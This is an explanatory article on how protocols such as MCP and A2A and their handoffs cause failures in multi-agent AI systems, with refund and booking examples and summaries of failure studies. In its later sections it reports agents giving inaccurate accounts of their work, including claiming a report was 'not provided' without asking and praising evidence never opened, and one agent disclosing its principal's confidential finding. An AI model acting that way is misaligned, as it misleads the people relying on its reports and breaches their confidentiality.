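# Communication Protocols and Handoffs as Causes of Failure in Multi-Agent AI Systems

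## How AI agents pass messages and work to each other

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Each agent is a language model that works over several steps, using instructions, tools and a working context (the text available to it at a given moment). Developers build these systems so that one agent can plan while another searches or writes code, or so that one company's agent can use the services of another's. The agents send each other messages containing text or data. Most designs also give each agent a role that defines its part of the work and what it may decide.

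In a handoff, one agent passes work to another, which continues from what it receives. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book a trip to Springfield, leaving Thursday and returning by Friday evening, with refundable fares only. A planning agent settles the details with the user and then passes the job to a booking agent. The text or record that the booking agent receives is the handoff artifact. If the word "refundable" is missing from it, the booking agent can follow its instructions exactly and still buy the wrong ticket. To decide whether one of the agents or the arrangement between them was at fault, we have to know what the arrangement required.

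### What a protocol has to settle

A protocol is the shared set of rules for an exchange: which messages exist, how programs encode them, in what order they may come and what each obliges the parties to do. The document that states the rules is the specification, and a program meant to follow it is an implementation. These ideas come from computer networking. Holzmann (1991), in *Protocol Structure*, lists five elements that a complete specification needs:

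1. the service that the protocol provides
2. the assumptions about the environment in which it runs
3. the vocabulary of messages
4. the encoding, or format, of each message
5. the procedure rules that keep the exchange consistent

Holzmann calls the procedure rules the hardest part of a protocol to design and verify, and a file-transfer scheme that W. C. Lynch described in 1968 shows why. A major computer manufacturer had already published the scheme in a manual. It sends text files over a telephone line, one character at a time and in both directions at once, and protects against transmission errors. It assumes that the line may garble a message but never loses, repeats or reorders one. The vocabulary has three messages: one with a positive acknowledgement, one with a negative acknowledgement, and one that stands for any garbled message. Each consists of a control tag and a character. The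 scheme has two procedure rules. A station acknowledges positively if the last message it received was intact, and negatively if it was not. It resends its old character if that message was garbled or carried a negative acknowledgement, and otherwise sends the next one.

These rules don't cover how a transfer starts or ends, or how a station decides whether an intact character is new. For example, suppose station B sends the letter z and station A stores it. The line garbles A's reply, so B sends z again with a negative acknowledgement, which the line also garbles. A reports the error. B then sends z a third time, now with a positive acknowledgement, and A stores it twice because the message marking it as a repeat never arrived intact. This happens even though both stations followed both rules. The error requires two transmission faults in a row, so the scheme works, as Lynch put it, "almost"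 all of the time, and testers will have great trouble catching the error.

Holzmann's explanation is that specification writers rely on their readers' goodwill and common sense to fill in what they left out. Language models probably make that habit worse, since they fill almost any gap with something plausible.

### Arriving, parsing, understanding

Unlike Lynch's stations, which only had to copy characters, agents have to interpret the messages they receive. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, therefore separates three layers. The communication layer covers whether a message arrives, the syntactic layer covers whether the receiver can parse it, and the semantic layer covers whether both sides understand it the same way.

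A dropped connection is a communication failure. A syntactic failure can occur when a protocol changes the name of a value. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. Its version 1.0 renamed the task state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to a version comparison from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A. A program that looks for the old name can receive the new message intact and fail to recognise the state. Developers guard against such faults with a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must have and their types.

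The survey gives the example of "Book a flight to Springfield", which passes all such checks. A human travel agent would ask whether this meant Springfield in Illinois or in Massachusetts. A log of delivered, valid messages is therefore not evidence that the sender and receiver meant the same city.

### MCP: an agent and its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use external tools and data. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* that MCP's software kits had recently passed 400 million downloads a month.

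The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a code editor with a built-in assistant. It connects to servers, which are programs running on the same machine or across the internet, and uses a separate client to manage each connection. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a server can offer tools (functions the model can call), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates for working with the model). For example, a database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with worked examples.

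A tool call begins when the client asks the server for its list of tools, which the host then shows to the model. The model picks one and writes the arguments. The client sends the call, the server runs the function and replies, and the host passes the result back to the model. The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests and replies as labelled fields. Without the version data that has to accompany every request, a call from the travel assistant could look like this:

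```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"destination": "Springfield",
                          "date": "2026-12-17"}}}
```

The reply repeats the id, so that the client can match it to the call:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "3 flights, cheapest 212 USD"}],
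            "isError": false}}
```

The model chose this tool based on its definition, which contains a name, a free-text description and an input schema. Software can check the arguments against the schema, and "Springfield" passes as valid text. But no schema can check whether the description is accurate, even though it contains much of the contract. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the official specification that covers these calls, gives an example of a tool that returns a temperature as a bare number and states the unit, Celsius, only in the field's description. If an agent reads 22.5 as Fahrenheit, no validator will detect the mistake.

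The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake, in which client and server agreed on a version and on each other's capabilities, and the sessions that could follow it (*Key Changes*, 2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so a server can handle it without reference to earlier requests. Servers must also answer a new request, `server/discover`, with the versions and capabilities they support. A server that needs more information during a call now returns a result marked "input_required" instead of sending the client a request of its own, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The revision also moved long-running tasks into an optional extension and marked three older features for removal after a notice period of at least twelve months.

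The model now has to keep track of some state itself. For example, without a session, a server that keeps a shopping cart has to return an identifier for the cart, and the model has to include that identifier in each later call. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string. If an agent leaves it out of a handoff, the cart still exists but the next agent cannot access it.

A modern problem similar to Lynch's problem with the letter z also arises here. If a web connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must now send the call again as a new request with a new id. The new id does not link the request to the earlier attempt, so a server that has already bought the ticket needs another way to recognise the repeat.

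Research on MCP often describes the older design. For example, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) uses repositories as they stood in September 2025 and still includes the session and the handshake in its description of MCP.

### A2A: one agent and another

A2A connects agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. In August, the project joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation, according to the foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). In November, the version supported by the software company MuleSoft was still 1.0.0, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

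*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the A2A standard to four objects. An Agent Card is a published file that lists an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. A Message carries content between agents. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. An Artifact is what the task produces. The design assumes that the other agent is opaque, meaning that the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

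In the travel example, the planning agent fetches the booking company's Agent Card from a fixed web address, reads which skills it lists, and sends a Message requesting a flight to Springfield. The booking agent could answer a quick question with another Message, but for a booking it opens a Task, whose state goes from "submitted" to "working". It finds two Springfields, changes the state to "input required" and waits. When the planning agent answers, the state returns to "working". The booking agent then delivers the ticket confirmation as an Artifact and sets the state to "completed". A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected, and no task can restart once it has ended. The project's guide *Life of a Task* explains that a correction begins a new interaction in the same context, with a reference to the old task.

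The booking agent itself reports the "completed" state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines that state as a successful finish, but the small sample agent that Ghumare prints posts its result and then marks the task completed without checking the content. A caller has to check the ticket to find out whether it is refundable.

A2A's "input required" state and MCP's "input_required" result both let the receiver ask a question, so Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that current protocols lack built-in mechanisms for clarification seems a little strong. But neither can make an agent notice that it needs to ask. For example, a booking agent that knows of only one Springfield will book without asking which Springfield was meant.

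According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for version 1, an A2A message consists of parts, each of which can be plain prose, a file, a link or structured data. The reference lists no field for a message type, so users who want an agreed vocabulary of requests have to add it themselves. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), which builds a protocol for nuclear licensing on top of A2A, states instead that each A2A message declares a type from an agreed vocabulary, so that software can tell what action it requires.

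### What the next agent receives

Both protocols leave it to the sender to decide what goes into a handoff. Four forms are common, and many systems mix them.

With a full transcript, the booking agent receives the whole conversation between planner and user. The transcript includes the refundable fare, but perhaps only in one sentence among several hundred, next to dates the user later dropped. The booking agent has to work out which statements still hold, and it can't see anything the planner didn't write down. The transcript may also be incomplete. An A2A client can ask for a task's history, but according to Google Cloud's reference, the server may return fewer messages than requested.

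A summary is shorter than the full conversation and takes less compute to read. The booking agent receives the planner's account of the conversation, such as "Springfield, Thursday to Friday, prefers mornings". If the planner omits the user's fare condition, the booking agent can't tell, because the summary looks just like one for a user who never set a condition.

A structured record has fixed fields, such as destination, dates and fare type. If the schema requires the fare type, software can reject a record without it before the booking agent starts work. But the schema only covers details its designer anticipated. If a user needs an aisle seat because of a knee injury, there may be no field for it, and the request will end up in a notes field or be left out.

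With shared memory, the planner writes to a store that both agents can read. The booking agent sees only the entries it looks up, as they are at that moment. Agents from two companies that communicate over A2A have no shared store by default, although a message can cite earlier tasks by their identifiers. Documentation from Pydantic, a maker of Python software, distinguishes the record of each task, which is stored in A2A's format, from the conversation context, which is stored in whatever form suits the particular agent. A2A has requests that fetch the task record but none that fetch the context.

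In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes what happened when the data company Eon moved three specialist agents behind A2A. The team found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origins for someone else to check it. This is one team's experience, and the team would choose A2A again.

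### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and MCP use the same set of capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. Their usual meanings come from RFC 2119, a 1997 internet standards document. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

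MCP's rules for tool results show the difference in practice. A server that publishes a schema for its output MUST return results that fit it, while the client only SHOULD check that they do. If the server sends a result that doesn't fit and the client passes it to the model unchecked, only the server has broken an absolute requirement. When a tool rejects a date because it is in the past, the client SHOULD pass that error to the model, which can then correct the date. When the server doesn't recognise the tool's name, the client MAY pass the error on. A client that withholds this error still conforms, even though the model isn't told what went wrong. Conformance tests, which compare a program's behaviour with the specification, can fail a program for breaking a MUST, but there may be a good reason for skipping a SHOULD.

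The advice on shopping-cart identifiers is weaker than any of these, because the MCP specification marks the passage containing it as guidance only. The passage recommends that a server report an expired identifier as expired so that the model can open a new cart, but it does not prohibit the server from returning an empty cart instead.

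## When the protocol is at fault and when an agent is

Suppose an online shop uses two agents. A support agent deals with complaints, and a payments agent, which another company built, sends money back to customers. A customer returns a kettle that cost 50 dollars. The support agent approves a full refund and sends this message:

```json
{"action": "refund", "order": "A-1093", "amount": 5000}
```

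The schema requires only that `amount` be a number. Both agents conform to it, but the support agent sends 5000 as an amount in cents and the payments agent reads it as dollars, so the customer receives 5,000 dollars instead of 50.

The protocol in this example is the refund schema and any text that explains it. MCP or A2A could carry the message, but neither specifies the unit of a number inside it. If the protocol is at fault, the refund schema needs fixing.

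Fault here lies wherever the repair should be made. Programming-language researchers use "blame" in roughly the same way. Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020) asked in *Does Blame Shifting Work?* whether blame is systematically related to where the bugs are, and concluded that it mostly is.

### Blame in software contracts

A software contract is a condition that a program checks when a value passes from one piece of code to another. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function that accepts whole numbers above 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. The caller is at fault if it passes 5, and the function is at fault if it returns 120.

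The same rule applies to some refund failures. The support agent is at fault if it sends the text "fifty" where the schema requires a number, and the payments agent is at fault if its reply leaves out a receipt number that the schema requires.

Blame is harder to assign when one piece of code gives another a function to call later, because the function's results can't be checked until it runs. Findler and Felleisen's system checks the values at that point and blames whoever supplied a bad one. By the same reasoning, a support agent that gives the payments agent a currency converter is responsible for the converter's results, even though the payments agent calls it.

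None of this catches the refund error, because 5000 is a number. Findler and Felleisen note that contracts generally check only certain aspects of what a function does. Their simplest contract for a square-root function requires only that the input and the result not be negative, so a function that always returned 7 would pass. A stronger version requires the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the input. The refund schema could similarly require that the number of dollars paid times 100 equal `amount`. The overpayment would then be the payments agent's fault, but without that requirement the agent has broken no rule.

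Sometimes the contract itself is at fault. *Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a contract allows a program to call a function only with positive numbers. The program complies and calls it with 42, but the contract's own test of the result calls the same function with 0. One existing enforcement method, "lax", let this pass. Another, "picky", reported the error but blamed the program, which had never used a zero. The paper proposed a method, "indy", that treats the contract as an independent party and blames it for the error.

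By their criterion, a system should blame a party only if that party controls the flow of values into the check that failed. They proved that "indy" always meets this criterion and "picky" does not, although both report errors in exactly the same programs.

This result doesn't quite fit the refund. "Indy" blames a contract for misusing a value during a check, but no check fails in the refund, so Dimoulas and colleagues' system would let the 5,000 dollars through without an error. Their result does establish that a contract can be a third candidate for blame, beside the sender and the receiver. Their criterion also helps to assign blame for the refund. The support agent chose the number but didn't control how the payments agent would read it, and the payments agent didn't control which unit the support agent had in mind. Only the schema could have settled the unit for both.

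In *Blame-Correct Support for Receiver Properties in Recursively-Structured Actor Contracts*, Vandenbogaerde, Stiévenart and De Roover extend contracts to programs that communicate by asynchronous messages, which is closer to how agents work. They argue that such programs are hard to combine because they rely on assumptions about their communication partners, which may turn out false if left implicit. "Amounts are in dollars" was one such assumption.

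### Rules that nobody can keep

A specification can be at fault because it lacks rules or because its rules contradict each other. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) studies contradictions with a deontic logic, a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, for two parties that act in step. In one example, two robots must lift a package together, and a robot that doesn't help gets a second chance. If it fails to help again and its partner tried to lift both times, it takes the blame. More generally, a party takes the blame if it omits an action it owes, withholds cooperation the other party needs, or does something it is forbidden to do.

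Kharraz and colleagues prove that a contract can be violated with both parties blameless. The simplest case is a contract that obliges a party to do something and forbids the same party to do it:

$$O_p(a) \land F_p(a)$$

A protocol can require party $p$ to do $a$, written $O_p(a)$, or forbid it, written $F_p(a)$. In a refund protocol, one rule might require the payments agent to pay every approved refund immediately, while another forbids it to pay while a fraud check is open. Developers might not notice the problem for months, because the rules clash only when a refund is approved while its fraud check is still open. Every possible next step then breaks one of the rules, which is how Kharraz and colleagues define a conflict.

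Conversely, they observe that if a contract contains no conflicts and no clause that is impossible from the start, at least one party is to blame for any violation. So when a two-party contract fails and nobody is to blame, the contract must be defective.

This covers only violations. Kharraz and colleagues also prove that nobody is to blame when the parties satisfy the contract, as they did in the original refund. A search for contradictions in the refund schema would find nothing, since "amount is a number" doesn't conflict with anything. Under this logic, the payments agent could be blamed only if someone first added a rule about units.

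### From broken rules to causes

An agent may break a rule without the breach contributing to the damage. Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet (2010) studied this problem in *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation*, as part of a project with lawyers on software liability. They distinguish necessary from sufficient causes. A component's fault is a necessary cause if the violation would not have happened had that component behaved correctly, which is close to the "but for" test in British law. It is a sufficient cause if the violation would have happened even if every other component had behaved correctly.

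Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, distinguish a breach of specification from a cause of failure by asking "what would have been the outcome if component C had behaved correctly?" In their example, three processes take turns using a shared resource, and two of them start too early. One collides with the process before it, while the other finds the resource free. Both break their specifications, but only the one that collides causes the failure.

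But their method starts from an assumption that rules out the refund. It requires that if every component follows its specification, the system as a whole behaves acceptably. In symbols:

$$L(S_1 \parallel S_2 \parallel \dots \parallel S_n) \subseteq P$$

The left side is the set of all runs that can occur when every component follows its specification, and $P$ is the set of acceptable runs. Engineers can sometimes establish that all these runs are acceptable for a device whose parts they fully specify, but this is a much stronger assumption for agents from different companies. Rushby writes in *Composing Safe Systems* that when a system built from components fails, the usual reason is that the components interact wrongly or in ways nobody intended.

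In the refund example, let $P$ be the set of runs in which the customer receives the amount that the support agent approved. The run in which the support agent means cents and the payments agent pays dollars is on the left side but not in $P$, so the assumption is false. The payments agent behaved correctly according to the schema, so we learn nothing by asking what would have happened if it had.

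A protocol's specification is at fault if every party can follow it and the result can still be unacceptable. Lynch's file-transfer scheme also fails this test. The test is fairly exact, but someone must define what counts as acceptable.

### Five verdicts on the refund

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, offer a more practical classification. They translate the text of agent protocols into formal models and have a program search for runs that violate a security property. They then sort each such run into one of five classes. The refund examples in this table are constructed:

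| Verdict | Meaning | A refund that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-Fail | The specification allows the failure because a requirement is absent or too weak | The schema says only "number" |
| Impl-Fail | The specification forbids the behaviour, but the program permits it | The schema says "whole number of cents", and the payments agent pays dollars |
| Both-Fail | The specification is weak and the program is also unsafe | The schema says only "number", and the payments agent pays out more than the order cost |
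| Model-Fail | The analyst's model contains an unsupported assumption | The specification fixes cents, but the analyst's model lets each agent choose a unit |
| Ambiguity-Fail | The documents do not settle what should happen | The specification says "amount in the standard unit of the currency" |

On the facts given so far, the refund is a Spec-Fail. It is close to an Ambiguity-Fail, since a bare "number" also leaves the unit unsettled. But an Ambiguity-Fail involves wording such as "standard unit", which refers to a unit but lets readers dispute which one. The distinction hardly matters for the repair, because someone has to add a sentence to the specification either way.

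Model-Fail is the verdict people are most likely to forget. An engineer who sees 5000 and 5,000 dollars in a log may report a missing unit because they overlooked a line in the documentation that says amounts are in cents. In that case, the payments agent broke a documented rule.

Zheng and Zhang also record how strongly the specification requires each property. If the refund specification said that senders SHOULD state the unit and the support agent didn't, Zheng and Zhang would count the omission as a "hardening gap" rather than non-conformance.

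The scheme has to be broadened somewhat to cover agents. Zheng and Zhang use "implementation" to mean protocol software, such as a development kit, which a programmer can patch. When a language model reads "cents" but pays dollars, the remedy may be a different prompt or a better model. An agent that follows every rule but acts foolishly fits only under Both-Fail, where someone has to decide what "unsafe" means without guidance from the specification.

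### Swapping the parts

All these verdicts depend on reading the specification correctly. A developer can also rerun the system, replacing only the agents or only the protocol each time, and see which change removes the failure.

In the refund example, the schema seems to be at fault. Suppose half of all suppliers build agents that count in cents and half build agents that count in dollars. If the shop keeps the schema and picks two new agents at random, they will disagree about the unit half the time, however capable they are. If it keeps its original agents and renames the field `amount_cents`, the refunds will be correct as long as the payments agent takes the name into account.

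If replacing one agent fixes a failure, that is weak evidence that the old agent was at fault. Suppose the shop happens to replace its payments agent with one that counts in cents, and the failure disappears. The schema still doesn't specify the unit, and the next supplier may count in dollars. A fair test therefore needs many combinations of agents.

It also needs new runs. In the three-process example, Gössler and Aştefănoaei show that correcting one process's record while leaving the resource's record unchanged produces a history that could never have happened. Editing an agent's log has the same problem, because if someone changes 5000 to 50, the later messages are still replies to 5000. The agents have to continue from the changed message, and because language models vary from run to run, they have to do so many times, which gives a success rate rather than a verdict on one run.

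Success rates bring a difficulty of their own. Suppose a team gives the same 100 varied refund requests to each of four set-ups and gets these invented results:

| | Loose schema | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents | 50% | 80% |
| Stronger agents | 80% | 82% |

The strict schema would add 30 percentage points for a company that uses the weaker agents, but only 2 for a company that uses the stronger ones. Both measurements would be correct, yet the first company would conclude that the protocol was the problem, and the second that the protocol hardly matters.

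If we assume that an improvement never breaks a request that already worked, then each improvement alone rescues 30 of the 50 failed requests, and both together rescue 32. At least 28 requests are therefore ones that either improvement would have rescued (30 + 30 − 32). Those 28 would not have failed without the loose schema, nor without the weaker agents. Both are necessary causes, so the fault does not lie with a single component. Averaging each improvement's gain over the two orders of making them would credit each with 16 points, but neither company would see a gain of 16 points.

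In the opposite case, the refund is fixed only if both the protocol and the agent change. Suppose the schema has no field for the unit, and the payments agent would ignore such a field if it existed. Adding the field changes nothing because the agent doesn't read it, and replacing the agent with one that does changes nothing because the field isn't there. Testing one change at a time would therefore clear both the schema and the agent. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* calls this group causality, where two faults together can meet the test for a necessary cause when neither does alone.

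The answer can also depend on how the analyst describes the system. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) discusses two lamps that depend on three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. The first lamp is on when at least two switches agree. The second is on when at least one of the three values is not in use by any switch. These conditions are logically equivalent, so the lamps always go on and off together. But when A is at 1 and B and C are at −1, a leading formal definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern, counts A's position as a cause of the second lamp being on but not of the first. This is because the second description includes an intermediate step for each value (such as "no switch is at 1"), and the definition allows the analyst to hold such a step fixed while changing A.

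For agents, the equivalent problem is where to draw the line between agent and protocol. A sentence such as "amounts are in cents" could go in the payments agent's instructions or in the description of the refund tool, and the model receives the same words either way. If the sentence is missing, one analyst will blame the prompt and another the protocol. A substitution test can't settle that dispute, so whoever runs the test should first list what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the protocol.

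### Shouldn't the agent have asked?

A natural objection is that the schema was merely terse and the payments agent was careless, because a competent agent would have asked which unit the sender meant. A human clerk who received a slip saying "refund 5000" for a kettle would call the sender to check. A2A has a task state, "input required", for such questions.

The strength of the objection depends on what the agent could see. If its context included the order record, with a price of 50 dollars, the agent paid out 100 times the price without checking, which is hard to excuse. This case belongs in the Both-Fail row of the table of verdicts.

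But suppose the order was for a 6,000-dollar piano, and the support agent wanted to refund the customer 50 dollars for a scratched leg. A refund of 5,000 dollars is now plausible, and if every earlier sender used dollars, the receiving agent has no reason to question it. The schema and the size of the error are the same, but even a careful agent would probably pay.

The receiving agent could ask about the unit every time. This would work if the support agent knew the answer, but it would add an exchange to each refund. A rule that receivers must always ask for the unit does the same job as a rule that senders must always state it, only more slowly.

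The support agent's developers can read the schema, but they can't inspect the other company's model or instructions, which that company may change at any time. If the safety of a refund depends on the receiving agent's judgment, the protocol relies on a requirement that nobody wrote down. Holzmann complained that specification writers habitually leave requirements unstated in this way.

Still, the objection is partly right. No schema can cover everything, and agents have to use judgement about the rest. But the unit of a payment is very easy to anticipate. It might be reasonable to blame an agent if it ignored evidence of a mismatch or a written requirement to ask, and to blame the specification if it omits something foreseeable that a few words would have settled. Sometimes both will be at fault. In the invented success rates above, the stronger agents might reach 80% with the loose schema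 because they ask more questions. That would show that asking helps, but the loose schema could still be at fault, since the strict one brings the weaker agents to 80% as well.

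## What studies of failed runs attribute to communication

Most published evidence on failures comes from traces, the step-by-step records of finished runs. Researchers collect the traces, and people or language models read them and label what went wrong. This method takes fewer resources than swapping parts of the system and rerunning it.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the best-known set of failure labels, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They took notes on what went wrong in about 150 traces, without preset categories, and then condensed the notes into 14 failure modes. Human annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions until they reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers then used a language model, which agreed with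 the human labels at a kappa of 0.77, to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a small software company.

The following shares, from the latest revision of the paper, add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels rather than of runs.

| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
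| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Many papers give 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, but those figures come from an earlier revision based on far fewer traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still quoted them in June 2026 and called the first category "Specification Issues". That category mostly covers agents that disobey or lose track of their instructions, though its name is easily misread as referring to gaps in a protocol's specification.

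The 32.3% covers more than communication failures. The largest mode in that category is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent. Only four of the six modes describe information that doesn't reach another agent or that the receiver doesn't use: missing clarification, restarted conversations, ignored input and withheld information. Together they make up just under 12% of all labels. But some of the system design failures could also be protocol problems. An agent may not know when to stop because it has no rule for stopping, much as Lynch's file-transfer scheme had no rule for ending a transfer.

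In one of the traces, a supervisor agent needs a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent has documentation showing that the username must be a phone number, but it doesn't tell the supervisor this when the supervisor supplies something else. The supervisor doesn't ask, and gives up after several failed attempts. A reader can fairly label this as either withheld information or a failure to ask. A written rule that login requests must state the username format might also have prevented the failure, but MAST has no label for a missing rule.

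Cemri and colleagues doubt that better protocols would fix this kind of failure. They note that MCP and A2A standardise messages between different suppliers, but these agents misunderstood each other within a single framework, where they could already communicate in ordinary language. They attribute the failures to agents' poor grasp of what other agents need to know. This is a good argument against expecting much from a common message format, but a weaker one against protocols in general, because a protocol can also require the sender to include particular facts.

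### Agents that work for different people

In the systems studied for MAST, agents shared a coordinator and workspace. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each represent a separate principal (a person or organisation). A buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's agent, or a law firm's lead agent might need documents that only a colleague's agent can open. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, about half of them legal work. Each agent ran in its own sealed container with private files and credentials, and could communicate with the others only through messages.

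They evaluated the runs in three layers:

- L0 covers what happened in each agent's environment, such as tool calls and changes to files.
- L1 covers whether the final product is correct.
- L2 covers how each agent behaved towards the others and whether it served its own principal.

Results can differ between layers. In one dispute over a broken service agreement, the supplier's agent and the customer's agent both filed a settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks at L1. But the supplier's agent had revealed a confidential finding about the cause of an incident, and only the L2 review caught the disclosure. L0 is needed to tell whether an agent's statements are true, for example whether an agent that claimed not to have a document really lacked it or had never looked.

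The resulting taxonomy, A²-Failures, has 20 failure modes. Several concern agents that never communicate. Lead agents tended to contact their colleagues only when the assignment named the documents those colleagues held, even though a directory listed everyone. In one antitrust case, the lead said an expert's report was "not provided", but the technical specialist had it and the lead had contacted nobody. The run still scored 0.75 out of 1.

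No agent in any of the traces went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took each other's word for what a document contained or whether a website was reachable. In one run, a coordinator praised its colleagues' evidence for having "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four, though the evidence happened to be sound. In another run, the only agent with web access wrongly concluded that it had none, because its usual tool had failed and it didn't try another route, and the team scored zero.

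Language models did the first pass of labelling behind this finding, and Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed things. Many of the sources were also in one agent's container, where other agents couldn't open them. Those agents could have asked for an extract or a second opinion, but they couldn't have checked the sources themselves. Still, some agents had independent access to the web and didn't use it to check.

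Agents did check when the task's rules forced them to. In one scenario, a trainer had to hand over a saved model, and the rules required a numerical comparison before release. The first comparison showed a large discrepancy, so the release agent rejected the file. It approved the release only after two later rounds showed no difference.

### How many of the failures belong to the protocol?

For each of the 20 modes, Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest where a repair would help most directly. The candidates include the model, the protocol, the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) and the mechanism (the rules of the particular task, such as those of an auction). They name the protocol for six modes:

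| Mode | What goes wrong | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts a colleague only if the task names what the colleague holds | protocol, model |
| Scope distortion | A delegated task drops or changes a restriction | protocol, model |
| Filing with a request outstanding | An agent submits its work before a colleague has replied | protocol, harness |
| Private state in the conversation | An agent reveals what its principal would keep private | model, protocol |
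| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two parties file records that should agree but don't | protocol |
| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a recorded action back to the instruction that authorised it | protocol |

Only the last two have the protocol as the sole candidate. The model is a candidate for at least 13 modes.

The number of failure modes counted depends on where we draw the line between protocol and mechanism. A rule that both parties must compare a file before its release could belong to either. The mechanism is also a possible cause of five more modes, including the failure to check a colleague's claim, and counting those raises the total from 6 to 11.

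Shekkizhar and colleagues also propose repairs, but they didn't test most of them. The closest they came was replacing A2A connections with a simple relay that passed messages directly, which made no systematic difference to the results. They conclude that the meaning of messages matters, not their transport, and recommend dedicated fields for an agent's capabilities, the origin of a claim and what the receiver may disclose.

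In one legal case, a lead agent collected one colleague's answer and submitted its memorandum without the assessment of a second colleague, who had the expert report and was still working. Early filing became more common as teams grew, which suggests that the cause isn't just one careless agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that current A2A software can't distinguish a request that is still in progress from one that is stuck. A2A's "working" state helps only in part, since a task can remain in that state whether or not the other agent is making progress. The lead could also have waited longer, and the trace alone isn't enough to determine which repair would have been better. The memorandum scored 0.95, so a developer who looked only at scores would have missed the problem.

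Shekkizhar and colleagues found no equivalent in MAST for seven of their modes, including the two they assign to the protocol alone. This is unsurprising, since two parties can't file conflicting records in a system that keeps only one. A low share of protocol failures in MAST's traces is therefore weak evidence of how often protocols fail between agents from different companies, which are the main reason for a standard like A2A.

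### Discussions that settle on a wrong answer

In some systems, the agents all answer the same question instead of dividing up a task, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with groups of this kind, on subjects including medicine, finance and ethics. They analysed the 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

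Each discussion could receive several labels. Failures of recovery, in which the group left a mistake uncorrected or abandoned a correct answer, appeared in 94.9% of the discussions, and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. People who hadn't seen the categories described the failures in their own words, and the categories covered most of what they described. Three annotators then used the fine-grained labels, and the overlap between their choices averaged 0.73 out of 1.

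The 94.9% is less informative than it looks, because a group that discusses a question for several rounds and still ends up wrong has failed to recover almost by definition. Comparing failed discussions with successful ones is more useful. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful discussions without giving it the outcomes, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35%. But a wrong framing of the question persisted through 8% of the successful discussions and 60% of the failed ones.

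Consensus problems became more common in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. The majority usually prevailed from then on. Across all discussions in six of the datasets, whether or not they succeeded, an initially wrong majority stayed wrong in about 41% and recovered in about 21%. An agent that was initially right when the majority was wrong was more than twice as likely to be overruled as to persuade the others.

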